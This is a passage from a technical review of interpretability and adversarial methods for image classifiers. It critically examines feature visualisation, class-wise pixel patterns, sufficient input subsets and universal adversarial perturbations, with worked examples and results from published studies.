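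They tested the standard Fourier method on Inception-V1, an ImageNet network also known as GoogLeNet. At each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. They did this for pairs of photographs of the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$), pairs of photographs of different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and pairs of a class image and a photograph of its class ($s_{\text{syn}}$). Rescaling the last of these gives

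$$\frac{s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the class image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of an unrelated class does. Comparing all the ImageNet validation photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the evaluation used a sample of ten classes, with ten class images for each.

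The value was close to 0 throughout roughly the first two thirds of the network, where a class image for "cat" was about as different from a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. Similarity rose only in the last third, close to the logit that the optimiser had maximised. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

The gap extended into layers that researchers usually describe as detecting object parts, where a good picture of a cat should produce similar activations to a photograph of one. Differences only in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat can have different textures from a photograph and still show a cat.

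Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would fail in the same way by repeating the comparison with two other photograph collections. One was a newer ImageNet test set, on which standard networks are 10–15 percentage points less accurate. The other contained only objects from outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in either collection were still much more alike than class images and photographs were. An ordinary change of subject or source is therefore not enough to explain the result, although class images may simply be much stranger than either collection.

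This is strong evidence against reading these class images as pictures of how Inception-V1 processes photographs. The images do raise the logit, but a network can have several routes to the same answer, and gradient ascent may find one that photographs rarely take. Other networks and restraints might do better, and the paper recommends the check to anyone who proposes a new method.

Passing the check would tell us less than failing it. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check without revealing that the cow is irrelevant to the unit. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

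### What a highest point says about the rest of a function

Even with a perfect optimiser, a more basic problem would remain, because knowing where a function is highest tells an analyst little about its values elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues prove this even for an analyst who is given the exact images with the highest and lowest scores, along with both scores.

Suppose the input is a single pixel between 0 and 1, the score is lowest (0) at a brightness of 0.2, and highest (1) at 0.8. These two functions both fit:

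- The score stays at 0 up to a brightness of 0.5, rises steadily to 1 at 0.8, and stays there.
- The score stays at 0 up to 0.2, rises steadily to 1 at 0.5, and stays there.

At a brightness of 0.5, one score is 0 and the other is 1. Any prediction there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, and always guessing 0.5 does just as well without looking at the visualisation. (The flat stretches mean that other inputs tie for highest and lowest, but giving them a tiny slope removes the ties and barely changes the example.)

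The theorem generalises this. Take any function $f$ in one of several broad families and any rule $D$ that turns the two extreme images and their scores into predictions. Then the family contains a function $f'$ with the same extremes for which

$$\max_x \, |f'(x) - D(x)| \;\geq\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Apart from constant functions, the rule can't even reliably say whether a new image's score is nearer to the highest or the lowest value. What the analyst already knows about the function determines what is possible:

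| What the analyst knows | Can the analyst predict the score of a new image? | Can the analyst tell whether it is nearer the highest or lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces, always rises or falls, or is convex | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
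| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A limit on the slope helps because it rules out sudden changes. If the one-pixel score can't change faster than 2 per unit of brightness, its value at 0.5 must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so neither function above is possible. Adversarially robust networks tend to have smaller slopes, so their class images might be more informative, but the analyst would have to know the limit.

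The four-pixel class image revealed the weights, but the method fails for linear functions with several inputs under the theorem's conditions, which restrict pixels to between 0 and 1 and include no penalty. With two pixels, for example, the functions $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ both reach their highest value at (1, 0) and their lowest at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) they are 1 and 0. A norm penalty can resolve this because it makes the size of each pixel's change depend on its weight. Geirhos and colleagues mention that regularisation could make such predictions reliable, so a restraint can sometimes add information about the classifier.

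Like the theorem on attribution methods, which Bilodeau also worked on, this is a worst-case result. For every function that an analyst reads correctly, there is another with the same extremes that the analyst would read wrongly. These misleading functions are simple enough for an ordinary network to represent, but training might rarely produce them, and how often it does is an open question.

### Can people predict a network from its visualisations?

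Experiments with people show how well visualisations work. They are more informative than asking whether a picture looks right, because the network's activations determine the correct answer. Most of these experiments study visualisations of units inside a network rather than of class logits.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants reference images for a feature map in Inception-V1. The references were either synthetic images from the standard method or photographs that strongly activate the map. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only one reference image,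 accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people.

So synthetic images contain useful information, but a simple search through the dataset provides more. The supposed advantage of synthetic images is that they separate causes from correlations. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually include the rest of the face, while an optimiser can draw the eye alone if only the eye activates the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by covering one of two places in a photograph with a square patch. Participants had to say which version would activate the unit more strongly.

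| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs and other alternatives | 66–67% |

The synthetic images had no measurable advantage. Simply choosing the version with the main object uncovered gave 63%. The patch had a fixed size and shape, so it may have been too crude to reveal finer causal knowledge, but the experiment does not support the claim that optimisation isolates causes better than photographs do.

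*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first kind of test to nine networks, with more than 130,000 responses. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network where both were tested. Synthetic images for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were substantially more useful than those for a standard one, but still far less useful than photographs. The test pairs in these experiments contained the photographs with the most extreme activations in ImageNet. When the researchers drew the photographs from the 99th percentile instead, which made the choice slightly harder, accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs also fell sharply, so people's understanding of a unit from its strongest examples doesn't extend far beyond them.

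Better restraints may make synthesised images more helpful for understanding class logits. Fel and colleagues ran a covering test with 174 people on units in the output layer of three networks. MACO images helped people significantly more than images from the standard method, which were not significantly better than no images at all. The test didn't include photographs, which had matched or beaten synthesised images in the other studies.

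Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always alongside other methods, including examples from the dataset. For instance, if class images for "train" keep showing rails, an analyst has reason to suspect that the network relies on them. The analyst would then test the network on photographs of trains without visible rails and of rails without trains.

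## Searching for pixels that turn any image into the class

Zhao and colleagues search for a class-wise pattern by choosing which pixels of the canvas to paste onto images of other classes. The search can't change the pixels' values, so it has much less freedom than the optimisation behind a class image. A pattern succeeds if the network assigns the target class to most of the resulting images, whatever else they show.

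A class image fills the whole frame, but a pattern that covers 5% of the frame has to outweigh the other 95%, which is a real photograph of something else.

### Running the search

Let $z$ be the canvas, $x$ an image from another class, and $m$ a mask with one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mixed image is

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot z + (1 - m) \odot x$$

Where the mask is 1, the mixed image has the canvas pixel. Where it is 0, the original pixel stays. The search looks for the mask that minimises

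$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -\log P_t(\tilde{x}) + \alpha \lVert m \rVert_1$$

where $P_t$ is the probability of the target class $t$. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network is confident of the target class. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the size of the mask and so discourages the search from copying the whole canvas.

The penalty weight $\alpha$ is about 0.2, which suits an average of $\lVert m \rVert_1$ over the pixels but is far too large for a sum. A 5% pattern on CIFAR-10 has 51 pixels, so summing would give a penalty of 10.2. Raising an image's target probability from one in 10,000 to 1 reduces the cross-entropy by only 9.2, so the total loss would be lower if the search copied no pixels.

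Each update uses only the sign of the gradient:

$$m \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big( m - \eta \,\operatorname{sign}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m} \Big)$$

The step size $\eta$ is 0.02, so a mask value needs 50 steps in one direction to go from 0 to 1. The search uses 20% of the test images in batches of four and passes through them five times. On CIFAR-10 that means about 1,800 images from the nine other classes and 2,250 updates.

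Finally, the analyst copies the 5% of pixels with the highest mask values from the canvas and discards the rest. The analyst runs the whole procedure on five canvases per class and keeps the pattern with the best score.

The networks in the code that Zhao and colleagues published take raw pixel values, whereas most ImageNet networks expect inputs with the average colour subtracted. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained on raw values from scratch, while the ImageNet ones are standard networks with some further training. The ImageNet patterns therefore describe slightly altered copies of the networks that other researchers download, which matters when comparing results.

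In the linear four-pixel classifier, the B image (0.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3) has a margin of −0.6. With a white canvas and the mask at zero, the gradient of the cross-entropy is about −1.16 for pixel 1, +0.39 for pixel 2, 0 for pixel 3 and −0.90 for pixel 4. The averaged penalty adds 0.05 to each. Each signed step therefore raises the mask values of pixels 1 and 4 by 0.02 and leaves the other two at zero. After 50 steps, pixels 1 and 4 are fully white and the margin is 2.6.

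Pixel 1 has a larger effect than pixel 4 here (1.8 against 1.4), yet both have a mask value of 1. Signed steps move every pixel by the same amount, so a mask value reflects how consistently a pixel helped and hardly reflects how much it helped. If the analyst keeps only one pixel, the choice between these two is arbitrary. With thousands of different images, exact ties are less likely, but the trimming step still ranks pixels by mask value rather than by effect.

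### What each canvas can supply

The gradient for one mask value contains the difference between the canvas pixel and the pixel it would replace. Where the two are equal, copying the canvas pixel changes nothing. The patterns the search can find therefore depend on the canvas. Zhao and colleagues compare four kinds.

A positive canvas is a picture of the target class. Its pixels have the colours and textures of real examples, so the pattern can contain a piece of the object, such as fur around an eye. This gives the search the most useful pixels to choose from, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. When a pattern cut from a photograph of a dog looks like part of a dog, the likeness comes from the photograph, because the network only determines which pixels are selected.

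A negative canvas is an image from outside the target class, so any success must come from how the selected pixels are arranged or from colours and textures the two classes share. A ship's outline cut by the search from a picture of a horse is better evidence about the network than the same outline cut from a picture of a ship.

A white canvas has no texture, so the pattern can only be a white silhouette or a scatter of white dots. This makes it the cleanest test of shape. But the pattern can't contain dark or coloured pixels, so a failure on white may only mean that the class needs colour.

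A random canvas serves as a control because it has no deliberate relation to the class. If patterns from it work as well as patterns from a positive canvas, the content of the positive canvas contributed little. But the search can still exploit chance arrangements in the random canvas, and even on CIFAR-10 it has 1,024 pixels to choose from.

The canvas can make a large difference even within one class. For "frog" on CIFAR-10, the same procedure on the same network produced patterns with predictive power from 0.135 to 0.383, depending on the canvas. Showing only the best pattern would hide this variation.

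### Results on ResNet-50

Predictive power is the rate at which the pasted pattern yields the target class, divided by the network's accuracy on real images of that class. For ResNet-50, Zhao and colleagues report these averages over classes:

| Share of the image pasted | CIFAR-10: pixels | CIFAR-10: predictive power | ImageNet: pixels | ImageNet: predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.028 | 502 | 0.000 |
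| 5% | 51 | 0.591 | 2,509 | 0.701 |
| 10% | 102 | 0.875 | 5,018 | 0.936 |

(The pixel counts assume the usual image sizes of 32×32 and 224×224.)

A CIFAR-10 network that is right 95% of the time wrongly assigns any one class to only about 0.6% of the images from other classes. Pasting in 51 pixels, 5% of the image, raises that share to more than half. The pattern is the same for every image, so its effect can't depend on a peculiarity of one image, as an ordinary adversarial example's might.

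The near-zero scores at 1% show only that the best-ranked 1% of the mask doesn't work by itself. That ranking came from a search for a mask that works as a whole, so a search aimed directly at ten pixels might do better. The table therefore gives a lower limit on what small patterns can do, and the steep rise between 1% and 5% may be partly due to the trimming.

### Faults in predictive power

Dividing by class accuracy is meant to compare the pattern fairly with real images of the class. If the network recognises only 80% of real trucks, a pattern that yields "truck" 80% of the time does as well as a real truck. But the division inflates the scores of patterns for classes that the network recognises badly, and the score can exceed 1.

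The ImageNet class "chain" scores 2.385. The network's accuracy on real chains is 0.26, so the raw rate is 2.385 × 0.26 ≈ 0.62. The pattern works on about six images in ten, which is good but not extraordinary. The score is also very imprecise, because the accuracy comes from ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of chains, of which the network classified 13 correctly. Given sampling error, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.38, so the same raw rate could give a score from 1.6 to 4.5.

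Scores like this one raise the ImageNet average. Multiplying each class's score at 5% by its accuracy recovers the raw rates, which average about 0.56 on CIFAR-10 and 0.50 on ImageNet. The ImageNet patterns are therefore stronger by predictive power but weaker by raw rate. Both rankings are correct, but only the raw rate measures how often the pattern works, which is what most readers will want to know.

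The choice of test images is a smaller problem. The main text describes scoring on images held out from the search, but the appendix describes scoring on all the test images, including the 20% that the search used. In the worst case, the pattern succeeded on every image used in the search and on a share $r$ of the others. An overall raw rate of 0.56 would then mean $0.2 + 0.8r = 0.56$, so $r$ would be 0.45. But a mask fitted to 1,800 images is unlikely to succeed on nearly all of them. Keeping the best of five canvases inflates the rate somewhat further if the same images are used to choose the best canvas.

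The paper also gives two different values for ResNet-50's mean predictive power on ImageNet at 5%, 0.701 in one table and 0.623 in another. That gap is larger than most differences worth interpreting, so comparisons between networks or settings that depend on a few hundredths aren't reliable.

Most of these problems are easy to fix. A report on a class-wise pattern can give the raw rate at which the network assigns the target class to unseen images with the pattern pasted in, the same rate with nothing pasted, and the network's accuracy on that class. A useful control is pasting a random 5% of the same canvas's pixels. If that also works, the effect comes from the canvas and the search has added little.

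### Patterns at successive training epochs

Zhao and colleagues also extracted patterns from a network at successive epochs of training, an epoch being one pass through the training images. The method suits this because each pattern can be compared pixel by pixel with the one before it, which usually isn't possible with two class images. If the canvas stays the same, any change in the selected pixels must come from the network or from the randomness of the search. Repeating the search at one epoch with the images in a different order shows how much change the randomness causes.

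Predictive power is a poor way to track such a sequence, because it divides by the class accuracy, which rises during training. Suppose a pattern works on 30% of images early on, when the class accuracy is 40%, and on 60% by the end, when the accuracy is 95%. The score falls from 0.75 to 0.63 even though the pattern works on twice as many images.

The sequence shows when a certain arrangement of pixels becomes enough to produce the label. The network may start using a similar pattern on real photographs well before or after that point, so the sequence also can't show that the network is coming to rely on the pattern.

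### Does a sufficient pattern show what the class means?

Zhao and colleagues' experiment shows that certain pixels in certain places are enough to produce a label. They present these patterns as what the network has learned about each class, which is a broader claim.

A small change to the four-pixel classifier shows the difference between the two claims. If we add the term $6(x_3 - 0.5)$ to the linear margin, and pixel 3 is the same mid-grey, 0.5, in every real image, then the new term is zero on all of them and the classifier's answers do not change. But pasting one white pixel at position 3 adds 3 to the margin, and no other single pixel can add more than 2. The margin rises steadily as pixel 3 gets brighter, so a search on a white canvas would include that pixel in its pattern, even though it has never affected the answer for a real image.

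A positive canvas avoids this particular problem because its pixel values come from a real image. But fifty-one scattered pixels from one photograph, surrounded by pixels from another, still create edges and speckles that neither photograph contained, and the network may be responding to those.

The "chain" pattern suggests that the gap is real. About 62% of unrelated photographs get the label "chain" once the pattern is on them, but only 26% of photographs of actual chains get it. If the pattern simply collected what the network looks for in chains, one would expect real chains to supply the same evidence at least as often. (Low accuracy could also come from confusion with similar classes, or from photographs in which the chain isn't the main object, so this is an indication and not a proof.)

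Another limitation is that the search looks for pixels that work at one position, while objects in photographs can appear anywhere in the frame. A quick test is to paste the finished pattern somewhere else. ResNet-50 averages cells that lie 32 pixels apart, so shifting the whole pattern by exactly 32 pixels barely changes its contribution, except through effects at the borders and the new surroundings. A shift of 5 or 11 pixels is more informative, because a pattern that represents a shape should still work after it, but one that depends on exact pixel alignment probably won't.

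The pattern that the search returns may not be the only one that works. In the linear classifier, a white pixel at either position 1 or position 4 turns the B image into an A. Someone who saw only the pattern with pixel 1 might conclude that pixel 4 is irrelevant, though the two have the same weight. Real networks probably have many such patterns for a class, since the frog canvases differ from one another. To find out, an analyst can exclude the pixels already selected, run the search again, and repeat until it finds no pattern that works.

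To test directly whether the network uses the pattern to recognise real images, the analyst still has to take real photographs of the target class and remove whatever the pattern seems to show. If the frog pattern looks like a rounded green outline and the network relies on it, frogs with a broken outline or a different colour should often lose the label. If they keep the label, the pattern was sufficient for "frog" but is not how the network usually recognises frogs.

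### Pixels that satisfy a network and mean nothing to people

The same question comes up for single images, where the evidence is more extensive. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, look for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set $S$ of an image's own pixels for which

$$P_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

where $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by the average colour, and $\tau$ is a high confidence such as 0.99. Their search works backwards. It removes the pixel whose loss reduces the confidence least, then the next, until nothing is left. It then restores pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence reaches $\tau$.

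On three CIFAR-10 networks, the average subset at 99% confidence contained 2.2–2.5% of the image, or about 22–26 pixels. These subsets look like a few coloured dots to people. Four participants classified 100 images using only the 5% of pixels that the search had ranked highest, and averaged 19.2% correct, compared with 10% for guessing. They averaged 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half. This doesn't mean that people need half an image, because the search picked the pixels for a network. People might do much better with 5% of the pixels if those were chosen to help them.

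Carter and colleagues call this behaviour overinterpretation: a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing people would find relevant. An adversarially trained network behaved the same way, as did an ImageNet vision transformer in the examples they show.

Part of the effect comes from networks being overconfident in general. When Carter and colleagues rescaled the networks' confidence to match their accuracy, the average subset for VGG-16 grew from 2.2% to 8.3% of the image, and only 23 test images still reached 99% confidence, down from 9,048. For a ResNet-18 the change was smaller, from 2.5% to 3.5%. Results based on an absolute threshold such as 99% therefore depend partly on how overconfident the network is.

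They next kept the best 5% of pixels in every image and blanked the rest. They measured the original networks' accuracy on these images, then the accuracy of new networks trained only on images like these.

| Network | Original, full images | Original, best 5% | Original, random 5% | Retrained on best 5% | Retrained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
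| ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The second column of results is less surprising than it looks, since the search chose those pixels to preserve the network's answer. Carter and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from the retraining results, that the subsets are real statistical signals in CIFAR-10 which any classifier could learn. They therefore blame the dataset as much as the networks.

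There is reason to doubt how far this goes, because the original network's predicted label guided the choice of pixels in every image, including the test images. A new network could therefore learn to infer that label from which pixels remain. This would explain why a ResNet-20 trained on the subsets chosen by a ResNet-18 reached 94.9% accuracy, while a ResNet-20 trained on complete images reaches only 92.5%. Removing 95% of each image seems unlikely to make the task easier unless the selection passes on some of the ResNet-18's better predictions.

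The random subsets have no such leak, because no predictions influenced the choice of pixels. Networks trained on them still reached 50–54% accuracy, about five times the rate for guessing. So 51 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image certainly hold a good deal of information about its class, but they may not hold enough for 95% accuracy.

### Many subsets for the same label

Sufficient subsets are mostly specific to the network that produced them. One ResNet-18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, a second ResNet-18, trained on the same data from different starting weights, reached 25.8%, a ResNet-20 reached 29.2% and a VGG-16 reached 27.5%. These figures are well above the 10% that the networks get on random subsets, so the networks do share some of the evidence.

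If a class-wise pattern found on one ResNet-50 fails on another that is equally accurate, it reflects the first network's weights, and we can learn little from it about frogs or CIFAR-10. A pattern has to work on thousands of images, which may favour evidence that networks have in common, but the only way to know is to test the pattern on other networks.

Even for one network, the subset depends on the algorithm. Removing one pixel at a time would take about 4 billion runs of the network for a single ImageNet photograph, so Carter and colleagues devised a faster version. It uses the gradient to rank the pixels and removes 100 at a time, which takes a minute or two for 32 photographs. With this version, Inception v3 needed on average 9.1% of a photograph to reach 90% confidence. The pixels for "pizza" lay mainly on the plate and the table, those for "giant panda" included bamboo, and those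 for "traffic light" were in the sky.

Across 1,000 photographs the selected pixels clustered along the borders, and Carter and colleagues infer that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. Their CIFAR-10 results make that inference doubtful. On the same networks, the faster algorithm produced subsets that clustered at the edges, but the exhaustive one did not. The exhaustive search did produce a cluster along the bottom border for the ResNet-20, but it moved towards the centre when they broke ties between equally unimportant pixels at random. They reply that every subset is sufficient whichever algorithm finds it, so each heatmap correctly shows what suffices. This is true, but pixels that suffice for a classification are not necessarily the ones the network relies on, and two correct heatmaps can highlight opposite parts of the picture.

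The faster algorithm also often removed the pixels with the largest gradients first. A saliency map and a sufficient subset for the same image can therefore have little in common even when both are computed correctly. The gradient measures how the score responds to small changes in the full image, while the subset keeps the score high when nearly all other pixels are removed.

The size of a subset may be more useful than its contents. Misclassified CIFAR-10 images had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones at every threshold, even though networks are less confident of their mistakes and would be expected to need more pixels to reach the same confidence. Averaging the outputs of several networks increased the subset size, and so did training with a random fifth of the pixels blanked out. This training raised the ResNet-20's accuracy on artificially corrupted images from 69.4% to 75.5%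 but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 1.5 points.

### Later methods

Two of the researchers behind class-wise patterns, Xingjun Ma and James Bailey, later developed a version for single images. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, learn a mask $m$ that minimises

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x_{\text{cp}}) \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert m \rVert_1 + \beta\, \text{TV}(m), \qquad x_{\text{cp}} = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot \delta$$

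where $f$ gives all the logits or the last feature maps, TV is the total variation, and $\delta$ is a random colour that changes at every step. The changing colour deals with a weakness of fixed fills. If the fill were always black, the search could drop an important black pixel at no cost.

Huang and colleagues use the method mainly to detect planted triggers, but they also compute masks for ordinary images. On a CIFAR-10 network, the example mask for a clean image was large and lay on the main object, unlike the scattered dots that Carter and colleagues found. Carter and colleagues require only that one class stays above a threshold, whereas Huang and colleagues require every output to stay about the same, which takes more of the image. They also penalise ragged masks, so some of the tidiness comes from the penalty, as it does with class images.

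Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, show how much such settings matter. Their masks must preserve the label, the probabilities and the network's internal activations, and the label must also stay the same when random noise fills the rest of the picture. For a photograph of a dog, a mask with about 5% of the pixels raised ResNet-18's confidence from 0.26 to 0.53. With strong penalties on area and raggedness, the method returned one small region. With weaker penalties, the mask covered most of the dog, and without the area penalty it covered the whole dog. In another photograph, the mask included the leash. Suhail and colleagues note that a network learns many decision rules for any given input, and any one of them may be enough. A leash in the mask is therefore only a reason to test photographs of dogs without leashes.

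Neither method replicates the search for class-wise patterns, since both explain one image at a time. No one seems to have independently replicated that search, so its numbers for ResNet-50 come only from the original paper. The code is public, and the search takes little compute by current standards. A replication that scored patterns on unseen images and tested each one on a second network would settle several of the doubts about the measure.

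## Computing a universal perturbation

A universal perturbation, unlike a class-wise pattern, leaves the original image almost intact. If it still changes the label the network gives to almost any image, the network must respond strongly to something in the perturbation. The conclusions an analyst can draw from this depend on how the search worked, because different searches on the same network can produce very different perturbations.

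### A size limit and a fooling rate

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set two conditions for a perturbation $v$:

$$\lVert v \rVert_p \le \xi, \qquad \mathbb{P}_x\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label that the network gives to image $x$. The first condition limits the size of the perturbation to $\xi$. The second requires a fooling rate of at least $1 - \delta$, so if $\delta = 0.2$, the perturbation must change the label of at least 80% of images.

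The choice of $p$ determines how the perturbation's size is measured. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the original limits were 10 for $\ell_\infty$ and 2,000 for $\ell_2$, each about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average image. But the two limits exclude different perturbations. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing them all by 10 meets the $\ell_\infty$ limit but gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 3,880, nearly twice the $\ell_2$ limit. Changing 1% of the values by about 52 each meets the $\ell_2$ limit but exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

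The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added, whether or not the original label was correct. An image counts as fooled even if the perturbation corrects a mistake, so the fooling rate is not the same as the loss of accuracy.

### The original algorithm

The algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of images one at a time. If adding $v$ already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise, it looks for the smallest extra step that changes the label:

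$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{k}(x_i + v + r) \neq \hat{k}(x_i)$$

The algorithm adds this step to $v$. If the sum is over the size limit, the algorithm projects it back, replacing it with the nearest perturbation within the limit. For $\ell_\infty$, this cuts every change larger than $\xi$ down to $\xi$. For $\ell_2$, it shrinks the whole perturbation by a single factor. The algorithm passes through the images repeatedly until the fooling rate on them reaches the required level.

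The smallest step that changes a deep network's label is too hard to compute exactly, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximated it with an earlier method, DeepFool. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and repeats until the label changes.

In the linear four-pixel classifier, the approximation is exact. The A image (0.9, 0.4, 0.9, 0.4) has a margin of 1.8, and the smallest step to the boundary is (−0.3, 0.3, 0, −0.3), which becomes $v$. A tiny extra amount takes the image across. Adding $v$ to the next image, the B image (0.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3), lowers its margin from −0.6 to −2.4. To turn it into an A, the algorithm adds (0.4, −0.4, 0, 0.4) to $v$, giving (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1). With this new $v$, the A image is classified as an A again, with a margin of 2.4. The next pass returns $v$ to (−0.3, 0.3, 0, −0.3), and the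 cycle repeats indefinitely. The fooling rate never exceeds 50%, and the final perturbation depends on which image came last.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of this problem, in which gradients from different images often conflict, so the updates oscillate. The problem is less severe with 1,000 classes, because images from 999 of them can move to the remaining one without conflict.

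### Gradient steps on an average loss

Most later methods update the perturbation on a batch of images at once. An untargeted search solves

$$\max_{\lVert v \rVert_\infty \le \xi} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i + v),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f$ is the network, $L$ is the cross-entropy loss and $y_i$ is the label that the network gives to the unaltered image. At each step, the analyst adds $v$ to a batch of images, computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to $v$, moves $v$ a little in that direction, and projects it back inside the limit. A search targeted at class $t$ instead minimises the average of $L(f(x_i + v), t)$.

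*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) concludes that these direct updates can match or beat more complicated methods, while the original algorithm is slow because it handles one image at a time.

In the four-pixel example, averaging resolves the conflict between the two images in favour of the larger gradient. The B image starts with the larger gradient because its margin is closer to zero, so the first step moves both images towards A. This makes the B image's gradient larger still and the A image's smaller. With a limit of 0.35 per pixel, the search ends at (0.35, −0.35, 0, 0.35), where both images get the label A, although nobody chose A as the target.

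Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an untargeted search can keep raising the loss on images whose predicted label has already changed, instead of changing the labels of the rest. A targeted search doesn't have this problem, because an image's loss approaches zero once the network is confident of the target.

### Fooling rates, old and new

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images and measured fooling rates on the 50,000 validation images. The last column of the table gives the rates from *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used the same number of images.

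| Network | Original, $\ell_2$ limit 2,000 | Original, $\ell_\infty$ limit 10 | 2025 method, $\ell_\infty$ limit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | – |
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | – |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 98.4% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 92.9% |

In the original $\ell_\infty$ results, VGG-F seems much more vulnerable than VGG-16, but the $\ell_2$ results suggest the reverse, and newer methods raise VGG-16's fooling rate above 98%. A fooling rate is only a lower bound on how effective a perturbation can be. A low rate doesn't show that a network is resistant, because a better search may find a much more effective perturbation.

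Even reruns of the same algorithm can give different fooling rates. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran the original method on GoogLeNet with 10,000 images, they got 55.0% instead of 78.9%. With 500 images, fewer than one per class, they got 15.9%, while the original experiment had reached more than 30%. Their own method reached 88.1% with 500 images. Before each update, it slightly adjusts the images and a copy of the network's weights to strengthen the original labels, so the perturbation must overcome stronger evidence. This makes the perturbation more effective, but someone explaining one particular network should note that the search also used altered versions of it.

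The original perturbations also fooled networks other than the ones they were computed for, with fooling rates from 39.2% (GoogLeNet to VGG-16) to 74.0% (CaffeNet to VGG-F). The networks must therefore share some sensitivities, though transfer is easier because all six are convolutional and were trained on the same photographs.

### Many perturbations for one network

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also computed five perturbations for GoogLeNet, changing only the random order of the images. The normalised inner product between any two was at most 0.1. This measure is 1 for two perturbations in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, so the five were nearly perpendicular, even though they looked similar. One possible reason is that the measure compares pixels at the same position. Two identical sets of stripes have an inner product of zero if one is shifted sideways by a quarter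 of a wavelength. A low value therefore shows that there isn't one special direction, but it doesn't show that the textures differ.

Because so many perturbations can fool the network, training it to resist a few doesn't help much. The researchers trained VGG-F for five more epochs, adding one of ten precomputed perturbations to each training image with probability one half. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round of training, the rate was 80.0%. Zhang, Benz and colleagues note in their survey that a network trained on fixed perturbations should be expected to resist only those, whereas in adversarial training the attack adapts as the network changes.

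### Choices that change the result

Rates are comparable only if the size limits are the same. A limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale equals 10/255 on the 0–1 scale, but other studies use 8/255 or 12/255. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) also uses an $\ell_2$ limit of 6.0 on the 0–1 scale, which equals 1,530 on the 0–255 scale. Many networks rescale their inputs, so an analyst has to apply the limit before that rescaling.

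Whether a network looks robust can depend on the norm. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested a version of CLIP adversarially trained against small $\ell_\infty$ changes. On average, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation lowered its accuracy by 6.6% of its original value, an $\ell_2$ perturbation by 27.0%, and a universal patch by 95.8%.

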